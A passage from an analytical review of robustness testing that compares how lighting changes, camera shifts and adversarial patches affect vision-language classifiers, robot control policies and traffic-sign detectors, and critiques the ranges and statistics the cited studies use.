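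Part of this loss may come from the software. A useful baseline would be to pass each photograph through the same software without changing the pose. To discourage distorted pictures, Ruan and colleagues trained a model to score realism and physical plausibility, using 120,000 examples that GPT-4o had rated out of five and volunteers had checked and corrected. When this model guided the search, average realism rose from 1.60 to 2.52 and plausibility from 1.39 to 2.57, so the pictures were still only moderately convincing. A picture can also be realistic without being recognisable, so these scores don't establish that its label is still correct. The video of real objects is a much better check, since the researchers knew which objects they were filming.

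### Changed light

In *When Lighting Deceives*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) relit 300 everyday photographs from the COCO collection by adding three lights to each. Each light could be anywhere in the picture, with an intensity from 0.5 to 1.0 and a radius from 10 to 50. The range therefore includes bright spots of limited size but no evenly dark room. They tried up to 4,000 lighting settings per photograph and used a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to redraw the scene under each one.

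*Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, April 2026) used the same 300 photographs but added a single triangle of coloured light. The search tried up to 10,000 settings to choose the triangle's position, shape and colour. The triangle had to fit inside a circle whose radius was at most a fifth of the picture's shorter side, so it could cover no more than about 5 per cent of a square picture. The table gives the accuracy of four captioning-based classifiers in the two studies.

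| Model | Unaltered | Three random lights | Three lights after a search | Triangle after a search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 97% | 71% | 46% | 29% |
| Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 98% | 81% | 64% | 23% |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 98% | 93% | 84% | 36% |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 93% | 67% | 51% | 11% |

The models rank differently depending on the kind of lighting. OpenCLIP does worst against the three lights but second best against the triangle. EVA-CLIP seems almost unaffected by random relighting, yet it fails on most pictures with the triangle. A developer choosing a model for its robustness to lighting would need to know which of these ranges the tester used.

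Some of the triangle's colours may also be impossible to produce with light. The triangle could be any colour from black to white, at a transparency of 0.5. If the software mixes that colour with the picture, a dark triangle darkens the object, which no lamp can do. For their physical tests, Zhao and colleagues shone a torch through coloured plastic and started the search from colours they had measured with the camera. That range is much narrower, so the digital figures in the table may overstate what a torch can achieve.

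Neither study's main safeguard shows whether people could still name the object. Zhao and colleagues capped the triangle's size to keep it inconspicuous, which leaves most large objects visible but could let the light cover a small one. Liu and colleagues penalised pictures that differed too much from the original and had GPT-4o rate naturalness on a four-point scale. The average was 3.65 for the original photographs, between 2.24 and 2.56 with random lights, and about 2.1 after the search. The pictures that were hardest for the classifiers were thus also the least natural, as one would expect if the search sometimes made the object unrecognisable. Asking people to name the object in the pictures the search selected would settle the question.

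### An audit without a range

*Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, April 2026) audits 22 vision-language models using fixed collections of difficult pictures. The audit has no angles or light levels to set, because the people who assembled each collection had already chosen its range.

ImageNet-A contains 7,500 unaltered photographs, each selected because ResNet-50 classifiers consistently got it wrong and gave the correct label a confidence below 15 per cent. The conditions shown are all physically possible, since somebody photographed them, but the failure rate does not measure how often such pictures turn up in use. CLIP models retrained to resist pixel perturbations averaged 34.17 per cent accuracy on ImageNet-A, lower than ordinary CLIP models. Engstrom and colleagues likewise found that such training gave no reliable protection against rotation.

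The labels in ImageNet-A are reasonably reliable, because people label about 90 per cent of the pictures correctly. Even if the other 10 per cent were unrecognisable and the retrained models had failed on all of them, the models would still have failed on 62 per cent of the rest.

Another collection consists of generated pictures of animals. Jia and colleagues searched for prompts that make an image generator produce pictures that classifiers get wrong. One prompt described two green dogs in clothes, stretching on a foggy day. Ordinary CLIP models correctly classified 38.25 per cent of these pictures. People would recognise a green dog as a dog, but few systems will ever have to classify one. To keep the pictures true to their labels, the search also rewarded a high CLIP similarity between each picture and a caption naming the animal. That is a weak check in a test of CLIP, because it relies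 on the same kind of model that is being tested.

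## Robot policies under changed cameras and lighting

A vision-language-action model is a neural network that controls a robot. It takes pictures from one or more cameras and a written instruction, such as "put the cup in the drawer", and outputs the robot's next movements. Roboticists call such a controller a policy.

A classifier makes one decision per picture, but a robot policy makes many per trial, so a single camera or lighting setting affects a whole sequence of decisions. The tester changes the camera or the light, lets the robot run, and records a failure if the task is unfinished when time runs out. Suppose a new camera position gives the robot a 5 per cent chance of an irreversible mistake, such as knocking a cup off the table, at each stage of a task. A one-stage task then fails 5 per cent of the time and a ten-stage task about 40 per cent. A mistake the robot can correct, such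 as missing the cup and reaching again, doesn't count as a failure if the robot still finishes in time.

Whether a policy counts as failing depends partly on the time limit. *VLA-GAUGE* (Xiao, Ye et al., 2026) allows 1.1 times the number of steps that people needed on average. *Eva-VLA* (Liu, Ruan et al., 2025) allows as many steps as the longest example in the training data. A policy that only slows down in poor light could fail under the tighter limit but pass under the looser one.

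### Sampled conditions

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, started from LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. It has four suites, called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long, and the last contains the tasks with the most steps. They generated 14,000 variants of 40 tasks by changing the camera, the light, the robot's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the background, the image noise or the layout of the objects. The camera and light changes were:

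- Distance: the camera moves back to between 1.01 and 2.00 times its original distance.
- Position: the camera moves around the centre of the scene, sideways and up or down, within cones of 15° to 75°.
- Orientation: the camera stays in place and turns by 2° to 10°.
- Light: the colour, the direction, the strength of specular highlights (bright spots on shiny surfaces) and the presence of shadows all vary, with no numerical limits given.

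The researchers tested ten policies on these variants, removed the variants that all or most policies solved, and balanced the rest across the kinds of change. This left a benchmark of 10,030 tasks. The table gives success rates before and after the removal.

| Policy | Unchanged | Camera, all variants | Camera, benchmark | Light, all variants | Light, benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 1.1% | 0.8% | 4.4% | 8.1% |
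| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 56.4% | 85.8% | 88.7% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3% | 16.8% | 10.4% | 68.2% | 76.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on all suites | 97.6% | 57.9% | 55.6% | 91.6% | 92.7% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 13.8% | 79.6% | 85.0% |
| π0-fast | 85.5% | 66.4% | 65.1% | 73.0% | 73.2% |
| Nora | 87.9% | 4.0% | 2.2% | 31.0% | 45.7% |
| WorldVLA | 79.1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 29.4% | 43.7% |
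| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 1.8% | 59.1% | 69.0% |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5% | 58.3% | 55.2% | 87.9% | 88.4% |

Removing easy tasks should lower every success rate. The camera rates did fall, but all ten lighting rates rose, Nora's by almost 15 points. The most likely explanation is the balancing, which changed how often each kind of lighting change appears but kept the range the same.

Of the other changes, varying the robot's starting pose lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success rate the most, from 97.1 per cent to 37.2 per cent. The rate fell to 76.7 per cent with image noise, 77.1 per cent with a different layout, 81.5 per cent with different wording and 92.4 per cent with a different background.

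The paper's abstract describes drops from 95 per cent to below 30 under "modest perturbations". Six of the ten policies did fall below 30 per cent when the camera changed, but moving a camera to twice the distance, or most of the way round to the side, is hardly a modest change. *LIBERO-Plus* also doesn't report how much harm a 2° turn does on its own. It sorts its tasks into five levels by how many of four policies (OpenVLA-OFT, π0, π0-fast and UniVLA) solved each one, though some figure captions call these levels "intensity". By definition, those four policies score 100 per cent at the first level and 0 at the fifth, so the falling curves don't show the effect of larger changes.

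Policies differ partly because the test moves only the fixed camera overlooking the scene, and some policies also have a camera on the robot's wrist. Under camera changes, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate was 59.7 per cent with the wrist camera and 16.8 per cent without it. When Fei and colleagues replaced the fixed camera's picture with plain black, three policies still finished between 43.0 and 67.3 per cent of tasks using the wrist view. But a wrist camera alone isn't enough, because π0 also takes more than one picture and still fell to 15.8 per cent.

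The task affects success about as much as the policy does. On the benchmark, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded on 88.3 per cent of Spatial tasks but only 38.9 per cent of Object tasks when the camera was changed. When the lighting was changed, π0-fast succeeded on 95.3 per cent of Goal tasks and 37.0 per cent of Spatial tasks.

Combining changes lowers success more than their separate effects suggest. In a further test of OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 runs per condition, success was 82.1 per cent with changed light, 57.3 per cent with a changed camera and 39.7 per cent with both. If the changed light had made the same share of otherwise successful runs fail whatever the camera position, success with both changes would have been about 48 per cent.

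The researchers also retrained one version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs, many with changed cameras or light. Its success on the camera tasks rose from 55.6 to 92.8 per cent. This means that the great majority of the new camera positions leave a policy enough information to finish the task. The result is weaker evidence that the policy can cope with cameras in general, because the training cameras were only 5° away from the test cameras, so the policy mostly had to fill gaps within a range it had already seen.

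### Searched conditions

*Eva-VLA* looks for the conditions that do the most harm. It has no camera variable. The search controls one of three things at a time:

- the orientation of important objects, which can turn to any angle about all three axes
- the position, radius and intensity of an added spot of light, which fades outwards from its centre along a bell curve
- the position on the table of an ordinary picture, such as a barcode, which serves as an adversarial patch

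The search method, CMA-ES, keeps a bell-shaped distribution over the settings. In each of 50 rounds it draws 10 settings, runs the policy under each, and shifts the distribution towards the most harmful ones. It scores a setting by how far the robot's movements depart from those in the unchanged scene, and adds a large bonus if the task fails. The bonus is necessary because a robot can finish the same task with many different movements. Liu and colleagues ran 500 trials per suite, 50 for each of its 10 tasks, and also tested settings drawn at random from the initial range. Comparing the two kinds of settings can separate the effect of the range from the effect of the search.

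The table gives failure rates averaged over the four suites. The OpenVLA-OFT figures come from the first version of the paper.

| Policy | What varied | Unchanged | Random settings | After search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Object orientation | 23.5% | 56.0% | 83.0% |
| OpenVLA | Light | 23.5% | 38.0% | 62.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Object orientation | 4.7% | 42.0% | 67.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Light | 4.7% | 25.6% | 48.2% |
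| OpenVLA-OFT | Picture on the table | 4.7% | 21.2% | 56.6% |

For OpenVLA-OFT, random lighting adds 21 percentage points to the failure rate, and the search adds another 23. Placing the picture at a random position on the table adds 17 points, and the search adds another 35, so the picture's position does more harm than its presence. Failure rates levelled off after 40 to 50 rounds, but they are still lower bounds on the worst case.

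Object orientation seems the most damaging variable, but it also has the widest range. Some failures may have nothing to do with vision, since a bottle lying on its side can be harder to grip than one standing up. Having a person steer the same arm through the same scenes would show how many tasks were still feasible.

Random light raised OpenVLA's failure rate on Long tasks by 13.7 percentage points, well within the range of 9.2 to 22.4 points for the other three suites. OpenVLA failed on 60 per cent of Long tasks under random light, against 28 to 34 per cent in the other suites, but it failed on 46.3 per cent of Long tasks even with no change. Its high failure rate on Long tasks is therefore weak evidence that errors build up over many steps. The results for OpenVLA-OFT fit that idea better, with an increase of 37 points on Long and 14 on Goal.

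### Why the two tests can't be combined

*LIBERO-Plus* and *Eva-VLA* share LIBERO's task suites and several policies, including OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT, and OpenVLA fails on 23.5 per cent of unchanged tasks in both. Their results are hard to compare because the ranges differ. Only *LIBERO-Plus* moves the camera. Both change the light, but *LIBERO-Plus* alters the colour, direction, highlights and shadows of the whole scene, while *Eva-VLA* adds a single bright spot, so neither range contains the other.

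OpenVLA failed in 95.6 per cent of runs under the randomly sampled light of *LIBERO-Plus* and in 62.8 per cent after *Eva-VLA* searched for the most harmful light. The search cannot explain the lower figure, because searching for harmful light should raise the failure rate. OpenVLA-OFT failed more often after the search, in 48.2 per cent of runs compared with 14.2 per cent in the sampled test.

Even that pair of results may come from two different policies. *Eva-VLA* reports that OpenVLA-OFT fails on 4.7 per cent of unchanged tasks, the same rate that *LIBERO-Plus* reports for the version without a wrist camera. The full version fails on 2.9 per cent. If *Eva-VLA* tested the version without a wrist camera, its 48.2 per cent should be compared with 31.8 per cent rather than 14.2. The effect of searching can therefore be measured only within *Eva-VLA*, by comparing its random and searched settings.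 Running its search over the camera and light settings of *LIBERO-Plus* would provide the missing comparison.

### Newer policies and real robots

*IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2026) repeated the *LIBERO-Plus* benchmark on six newer policies, running all 10,030 tasks three times per policy. The table shows success rates for five of them. The researchers consider only the first three results in the table faithful to the official test procedure.

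| Policy | Unchanged | Camera | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.5% | 70.6% | 96.8% |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 97.9% | 64.4% | 94.9% |
| FastWAM | 96.6% | 44.7% | 94.2% |
| UnifoLM-VLA-0 | 97.9% | 57.0% | 93.7% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 98.1% | 40.2% | 94.5% |

Over this range, changed lighting has almost stopped being a problem, but changed cameras still lower scores by 26 to 58 points. The policy that does best on unchanged tasks does worst when the camera moves. *AnyCamVLA* (2026) attributes this weakness to policies overfitting to their training viewpoints because they work from 2D images with no information about the camera's position.

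Several groups have since trained policies to cope with new viewpoints. Huang (2026), in *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies*, rendered the same moment from two camera positions and trained the policy to move the same way in both. This raised success on the *LIBERO-Plus* camera tasks to 87.2 per cent, compared with 79.8 per cent for ordinary training on the same images. On a real robot with cameras in positions not used in training, success rose from 53.3 to 74.4 per cent. With three tasks and ten runs per task at each camera position, those percentages fit 48 and 67 successes out of 90, and the 21-point gain exceeds the margin of error of about 14 points.

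The size of the drop again depends on the test. *VersaCamVLA* (2026) reports that π0.5 lost 16 points at unfamiliar camera positions, compared with 26 in the test by Wang and colleagues. *VersaCamVLA* used RoboTwin 2.0, a different set of simulated tasks, with images from four cameras and a different range of positions. The paper's own policy lost less than 1 point in the same test.

Real cameras can also create conditions in which failure is weak evidence about the policy. *From Fixed to Free Cameras* (2026) tests repositioned and hand-held cameras, and traces failures mainly to objects at the edge of the picture, movements beyond the arm's reach, and the arm blocking the camera's view. In *Eva-VLA*, Liu and colleagues also ran OpenVLA on a real arm, with 50 trials of each kind of change, and the average attack success rate was 44.6 per cent. Calculating the attack gain would require subtracting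 the same arm's failure rate on unchanged scenes.

*VLA-GAUGE*, from October 2026, comes closest to measuring how failure varies with the size of a change. Xiao and colleagues tested 268 settings one at a time, including camera turns from 2° to 10°, on 18 scenes with the two policies that had done best on unchanged tasks. They report a separate success rate for each angle, unlike *LIBERO-Plus*, which pools its camera figures.

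They then used these results to build harder tests. For each variable, they kept the settings that reduced performance most or best separated the two policies. From the resulting combinations, they mostly chose those that reduced performance most without causing total failure. Twelve policies retained on average 9.3 per cent of their original performance under the three chosen combinations. The average was 16.5 per cent when the combination affected only one of vision, spatial layout and control, and 2.9 per cent when it affected all three. The paper calls the combinations "representative", but because they were selected largely for how much they reduced performance, the scores are closer to the result of a search for harmful conditions than to an average over likely ones.

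In about half of the runs of the combined test, the software could also draw new settings a third and two thirds of the way through the task. A robot might therefore locate a cup under one set of conditions and have to grasp it under another. A test that fixes the conditions at the start can't show how the robot handles that change.

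## Simulated ranges compared with physical ones

Most of the ranges in the robot tests were simulated, as are those in many patch tests. Bagley and colleagues complain that researchers often evaluate patches only digitally, which leaves out the effects of printing and photographing them. A simulated range can also differ from a physical range with the same description. "Rotated by up to 45°" and "brightness varied by 25 per cent" each have more than one meaning, and a patch that works under one meaning may fail under another.

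### Angles and light levels in software

Software usually rotates a patch within the plane of the picture, as Athalye and colleagues did with their flat images, so the patch covers about as many pixels as before. A real patch on a flat sign appears at 71 per cent of its full width when the camera is 45° to the side, 50 per cent at 60° and 17 per cent at 80°. Rotation within the picture, even through 360°, never produces these side views. Some software applies the correct perspective but still pastes a clean patch over a photograph, without the glare and shadow that would fall on a real one.

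Rotation within the picture is also ambiguous, because tilting the camera turns the sign and the patch together, whereas sticking the patch on crooked turns only the patch.

A brightness factor is even harder to translate into a light level. Most cameras store brightness on a curve, so doubling the light multiplies a mid-grey pixel by only about 1.4. Multiplying stored pixels by 0.75 to 1.25 represents roughly a threefold range of light, but only if the exposure stays the same. Automatic exposure cancels much of the change by shortening the exposure when the light gets stronger. With a fixed exposure, strong light turns pale areas pure white and erases any pattern in them.

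The type of lamp can matter as well. For *Robust Assessment of Real-World Adversarial Examples*, Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero (2020) stuck 2-inch printed patches on a sheet of Plexiglas between a camera and a green vase. They fixed the camera's exposure, focus and white balance, and lit the scene with either a 390-lumen halogen bulb or a 450-lumen LED bulb. Without a patch, the detector found the vase in every frame under both bulbs. With the vase 10 inches behind one of the patches, it found the vase in all 500 frames under the LED but in only 30 of 500 under the halogen bulb, an attack gain of 94 percentage points. The bulbs' rated outputs differ by only 15 per cent. The 500 frames show an unchanging scene, so they are closer to one trial per bulb than to 500. The researchers had varied brightness and contrast when they designed the patches, but this evidently didn't make this one work under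 the LED.

### The same views, photographed and rendered

AdvScene, which Yuan and Zhang published in May 2026, is a method for predicting where a printed patch will work. They checked it against photographs of seven objects: three road signs, a laptop, a book, an envelope and a binder. There were about 305 photographs per scene on average. For each object, they did the following:

1. They photographed the bare object from many positions and built a 3D reconstruction by Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a cloud of small coloured blobs that software can draw from new viewpoints.
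2. They chose one photograph, the anchor view, and designed a patch in it that would make a classifier output a chosen wrong label.
3. They added the patch to the reconstruction, with constraints to keep it attached to the object's surface.
4. They printed the same patch, stuck it on the real object and photographed it from many positions.
5. They estimated the camera's position for each photograph, rendered the reconstruction from there and ran the classifier on both pictures.

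A simpler flat-image method, used for comparison, transforms the patch as a two-dimensional picture to suit each view and pastes it onto a render of the bare scene. The pasted patch can look nearly front-on where a real one would look nearly edge-on. The table gives the attack success rate in the photographs and the rate each method predicted.

| Distance | Angle | Photographs | Flat-image method | AdvScene |
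|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.6% | 50.0% | 58.6% |
| Under 1 m | 15° to 45° | 30.2% | 57.7% | 31.7% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.2% | 59.9% | 0.0% |
| 1 to 3 m | Under 15° | 60.7% | 44.5% | 63.7% |
| 1 to 3 m | 15° to 45° | 49.0% | 47.2% | 53.4% |
| 1 to 3 m | Over 45° | 66.9% | 55.6% | 61.6% |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.7% | 13.9% | 42.2% |
| Over 3 m | 15° to 45° | 20.2% | 8.3% | 34.8% |
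| All | All | 45.3% | 51.7% | 46.0% |

Within 1 metre, the real patches went from working in most views to working in almost none as the camera moved to the side. The flat-image method predicted that their success rate would rise slightly. AdvScene's predicted success rates were within 5 points of those measured from the photographs at all three camera angles.

Yuan and Zhang explain the flat-image method's error by saying that a pasted patch keeps its front-on appearance in oblique views. This is reasonable, but it can't be the whole explanation, because beyond 45° the real patches failed almost every time within 1 metre and had their highest success rate of all between 1 and 3 metres. How much a flat patch appears to narrow depends on the angle and hardly at all on the distance. One possible reason for the difference is that the results at the two distances come from different objects,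 each with its own patch. For example, the researchers may have photographed the envelope mostly from close up and the road signs mostly from further away. The paper doesn't break these results down by object or define the angle. If the angle is measured from the anchor view rather than from head-on, some views "over 45°" could face the patch quite squarely.

### Errors that cancel in the totals

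The flat-image method's total of 51.7 per cent is only 6.5 points above the photographs' 45.3 per cent. Yuan and Zhang express this as 93.54 per cent consistency, but the method was wrong by 60 points in one cell. The totals are close because it overestimated success in two cells and underestimated it in the other six, so the errors partly cancelled out.

The error in the total is the sum of w × e over all cells, where w is the share of photographs in a cell and e is the method's error in that cell. Errors of opposite sign cancel, and how completely they cancel depends on the chosen camera positions.

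The same caution applies to AdvScene's total, which is only 0.7 points too high. Beyond 3 metres, AdvScene overestimated success by 17 points at angles below 15° and by 15 points at wider angles, while its largest underestimate in any cell was 5 points. The total could be this close only if no more than about 30 per cent of the photographs were taken from beyond 3 metres.

The paper doesn't give the number of photographs in each cell. If all eight cells counted equally, the physical success rate would be 39.3 per cent, and the predicted rates would be 42.1 per cent for the flat-image method and 43.2 per cent for AdvScene. The flat-image method would then have the more accurate total, even though its average absolute error per cell is 19 percentage points, compared with 6 for AdvScene.

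The physical success rate depends just as much on the mix of views. If the same patches were photographed evenly across the three bands of angle, the rate would be 31 per cent within 1 metre, 59 per cent between 1 and 3 metres, and 22 per cent beyond 3 metres. Most of a car's views of a road sign are from beyond 3 metres and close to head-on, where the real patches succeeded a quarter of the time and AdvScene predicted 42 per cent.

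Errors can also cancel within a cell, because the comparison is between success rates, not individual pictures. Overall, the patch succeeded in 45.3 per cent of photographs and 46.0 per cent of renders. Those successes could have come from nearly the same views or from almost entirely different ones, with the photograph and the render disagreeing in up to 91 per cent of pairs. Yuan and Zhang had matched pairs, so they could have applied a much stricter test by counting how often the two agreed.

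### The operational envelope

With a reconstruction that behaves enough like the real scene, a tester can map the operational envelope, the set of conditions under which the patch succeeds. In the notation used earlier, for one scene and one fixed patch d,

envelope = { t in T : F(d, t) = 1 }.

The average failure rate is the probability that a condition drawn from the sampling distribution falls inside the envelope. A tester who knows the envelope can therefore recalculate the average for any distribution over the same range without rerunning the test, which makes the envelope more useful than any single success rate.

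Yuan and Zhang mapped envelopes in 59 reconstructed single-object scenes from the CO3D dataset and 28 street scenes from Waymo's driving recordings. They varied nine settings: three ways of turning the camera, three ways of moving it relative to the object, and three changes to the zoom and framing. They used 91 values for each setting and three slightly noisy versions of each value, giving 2,457 views per scene.

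Attacks aimed at a chosen label worked best near the anchor view and weakened quickly as the camera moved away from it. Rolling the camera reduced success the least, since the patch stays the same size and turns with the object. In the street scenes the envelopes were lopsided, because a car passes a sign on one side only. Larger patches succeeded more often but still failed at steep angles. Moving a patch to a different scene containing the same kind of object cut its success rate almost to the rate without a patch, so an envelope measured in one place does not reliably predict the envelope in another.

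The test varied one setting at a time, so it measured each envelope along nine lines and not its full shape. In the photographs, moving beyond 45° ruined the patches within 1 metre but not between 1 and 3 metres, which suggests that a limit measured at one distance can be wrong for another.

The street results also go well beyond what the photographs support. With the photographs, Yuan and Zhang tested whether a classifier would give a chosen wrong label, mainly at short range, whereas the street tests counted signs that detectors missed. They say they concentrate on near and medium distances, where renders and photographs agreed best. But a car's camera rarely gets within 3 metres of a roadside sign, and the paper gives distances in the street tests only as multiples of the anchor distance.

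AdvScene did not test light, shadow, weather, motion blur or reflections, so its results don't show how an envelope changes between noon and dusk.

### How wide the design range has to be

Yuan and Zhang also used the CO3D reconstructions to test how EOT strength affects the envelope. They designed patches at four strengths and tested them over the same views.

| | No EOT | Weak | Strong | Very strong |
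|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation within the picture | None | ±5° | ±20° | ±30° |
| Size factor | 1 | 0.95 to 1.05 | 0.7 to 1.25 | 0.6 to 1.4 |
| Perspective distortion | None | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Brightness factor | 1 | 0.95 to 1.05 | 0.75 to 1.25 | 0.65 to 1.35 |
| Random views per step | None | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Success across views | Almost none | Slightly better | Much better | No consistent further gain |

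The largest improvement came between the weak and strong settings, where the span of sizes grew from 1.1-fold to 1.8-fold. Extending the span to 2.3-fold added little. Ji and colleagues' design range for traffic signs lies between the weak and strong settings, so a wider range might have helped their patches.

All the settings change together from column to column, including the number of random views per step, so the table alone can't show that the range caused the improvement. A second test separates some of them. Patches designed with only geometric changes (cropping, perspective, rotation, shifting and scaling) did nearly as well across viewing angles as patches designed with the full set of changes. Patches designed with only blur, noise and compression, or with only a degraded camera, hardly worked. Over distance, the full set did better than geometric changes alone. The range of geometric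 changes therefore seems to account for most of the gain, though it's still unclear how much of it came from drawing more views per step.

These design transformations are mostly changes to a flat picture, and such changes predicted physical success very poorly within 1 metre. They can still help an attacker design the patch, because the design range can push it towards a pattern that works in many views, even if the range does not predict which views those will be.

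### Real road signs, simulated patches

A larger benchmark, *REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2023), uses real photographs and simulates only the patch. It contains 14,651 traffic signs from 8,433 street photographs. *REAP* estimates each sign's perspective from its corners or outline, and its lighting by comparing its darkest and lightest areas with a standard drawing of the sign. Software then warps a patch to fit the sign and adjusts the patch's contrast and brightness to match.

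The distances, angles, lighting and backgrounds come from photographs of real roads, in whatever proportions the photographers happened to record them. But each sign appears in only one photograph, so a tester can't view the same sign from another angle or in different light.

For comparison, the researchers used a simpler simulation, of a kind common in earlier work, both to design and to test patches. It pastes a drawing of a sign, rotated by up to 15°, at a random place on a background photograph. The table shows how often three detectors missed or mislabelled a sign they had detected without the patch. The small patch is 10 inches square, the medium one is 10 by 20 inches, and the large one consists of two medium patches.

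| Patch | Test | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Drawn signs | 73.1% | 88.6% | 56.9% |
| Small | Real signs | 39.2% | 38.9% | 28.0% |
| Medium | Drawn signs | 88.3% | 91.1% | 72.6% |
| Medium | Real signs | 56.1% | 52.8% | 38.4% |
| Large | Drawn signs | 99.6% | 100.0% | 96.4% |
| Large | Real signs | 82.0% | 86.1% | 83.5% |

The simpler simulation overestimated every attack's success rate by 13 to 50 points. It also made YOLOF look 15 points more vulnerable than Faster R-CNN to the small patch, although the two were equally vulnerable on real signs. Hingun and colleagues found no clear relationship between simulated and real success rates across types of sign, so a tester couldn't simply scale the simulated figure down.

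Part of the gap could come from the patches, since the researchers designed a separate set for each test. They checked this with detectors trained to resist patches. Small patches designed on drawn signs fooled the resistant version of Faster R-CNN on 43.9 per cent of drawn signs but only 2.7 per cent of real ones. Patches designed on real signs fooled it on 5.1 per cent of real signs. For this detector, the test conditions account for nearly all of the difference.

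*REAP*'s conclusion that existing attacks fail on most images holds for the small patch but not for the large one, which succeeded on more than 80 per cent of real signs. The researchers note that the large patch is close in size to those used in earlier physical attacks.

Leaving out the lighting adjustment raised the attack's success rate by 23 points for YOLOF and 14 for Faster R-CNN, while simplifying the perspective had a smaller effect. This is probably because signs in street photographs rarely run from full black to full white, so the adjustment reduces the patch's contrast. Random colour changes during design didn't help the attacker. Faster R-CNN's miss rate was about 16 per cent with them and 15.4 per cent without.

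This seems to contradict AdvScene, where geometry determined almost all of the results. But AdvScene did not include lighting, and most readable signs in street photographs probably face the camera fairly squarely. In each test, the factor with the widest range mattered most, so neither test shows whether light or angle matters more in general.

To check their rendering, Hingun and colleagues photographed 11 signs in four scenes, with and without a real patch. The full perspective transformation put the patch's corners about a third closer to their true positions than shifting and scaling alone did. This confirms that the rendered patches look roughly right, but not that detectors respond to them as they do to printed ones. Yuan and Zhang measured that, though with far fewer objects. REAP's main result is therefore that two simulations disagree. The more realistic one is probably closer to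 physical results, but the benchmark doesn't establish by how much.

### A simulator for fair comparisons

*PADetBench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2024) replaced real photographs entirely with images from CARLA, a driving simulator, to control the conditions. It tested 23 physical attacks on 48 detectors. In the main test, every attack on cars or people was tested under the same 7,200 combinations of object, weather, position, distance and viewing direction. No two physical tests can match that closely, because the sun moves while researchers change the patch.

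Lian and colleagues found that many attacks did worse than their inventors had reported. To find out why, they removed rain, snow, fog, night and long distances from the tests, and got almost exactly the published results. The table compares this narrow range with the full one for ACTIVE, a pattern that covers a whole car. The full-range scores are average precision. The paper doesn't label the narrow-range scores, so the comparison assumes they use the same measure. A lower score means a more effective attack.

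| Detector | Range | Plain car | Random pattern | ACTIVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv7 | Narrow | 93 | 85 | 41 |
| YOLOv7 | Full | 91 | 77 | 76 |
| PVT | Narrow | 89 | 78 | 51 |
| PVT | Full | 83 | 72 | 36 |

Against YOLOv7, ACTIVE lowers the score by 44 points more than a random pattern does in the narrow range, but by only 1 point more in the full range. Lian and colleagues present this as a general effect of leaving out difficult conditions. Against PVT, however, ACTIVE's lead over the random pattern grows from 27 points to 36 as the range widens. The two runs may differ in other ways, but on these figures, adding bad weather and distance reduces ACTIVE's advantage over a random pattern against YOLOv7 and increases it against PVT.

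*PADetBench* does not check its simulator against physical patches. To show that its images are realistic, it presents a set from which readers try to pick out the simulated ones, although all of them are simulated. This tests whether people can tell simulated images from real ones, but a detector may respond to textures that people ignore.

ShapeShifter, the EOT attack that Răduţoiu and colleagues later tested with three cameras, was originally designed to attack Faster R-CNN. In a small simulated test at different distances, it lowered that detector's recall, the share of signs found, only from 89.1 to 86.1 per cent. Either the patch is weak under these conditions or the simulator weakens it. Running the detector on photographs of the same patch at the same distances would show which explanation is right.

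### Matching the settings

A tester could try to remove the discrepancy by measuring the physical conditions and using the same values in the simulation. Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024) tried this in *Breaking the Illusion*, in a room with a fixed set of objects, including a bottle, a cup and a tennis racket. They printed a patch that makes the detector YOLOv3 miss objects elsewhere in the picture, then varied the patch's angle and the lighting. For the digital version, they inserted the same patch into a picture and applied the matching change.

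The digital and physical patches tolerated fairly similar rotations. Both kept working when turned up to about 40° around two of the axes, and stopped working beyond about 20° around the third, which seems to be the line from the camera to the patch. The digital patch was somewhat stronger throughout.

Digital testing alone would not have shown that brightness affects the printed patch. The researchers varied the room's light from 4 to 61 lux with the camera's exposure fixed. The digital patch worked equally well over the whole range, while the printed one worked in dim light but stopped working once the picture was bright enough to turn parts of it pure white.

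The largest published discrepancy came from coloured light. Schack and colleagues lit the room with a coloured bulb and trained a small neural network to find the digital colour settings that best reproduced its effect. Even then, the detector's average precision was 0.40 with the printed patch and 0.14 with the digital one. They report this 26-point gap as a difference of about 64 per cent, relative to 0.40. It comes from one colour of light, one patch and one arrangement of objects, so it does not establish the typical error of a simulation.

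The results over all colours are better evidence. The printed patch failed between 200° and 300° on the colour wheel, roughly from blue to magenta. The digital patch was only slightly disturbed, and at different hues, between 150° and 200°. Schack and colleagues suggest that changing colours in software can't reproduce all the effects of a coloured lamp, because different materials reflect and scatter light differently. They repeated the brightness and colour tests with a second camera, but used only one room and ordinary printer paper, so outdoor results could differ in either direction.

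Some recent papers draw more optimistic conclusions about whether simulated attacks work in print. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes printing its patches, photographing them and placing them in real scenes, and concludes that the attack keeps its effectiveness. This is compatible with the results above, since a patch can still work after being printed but succeed much less often than a simulation predicts.

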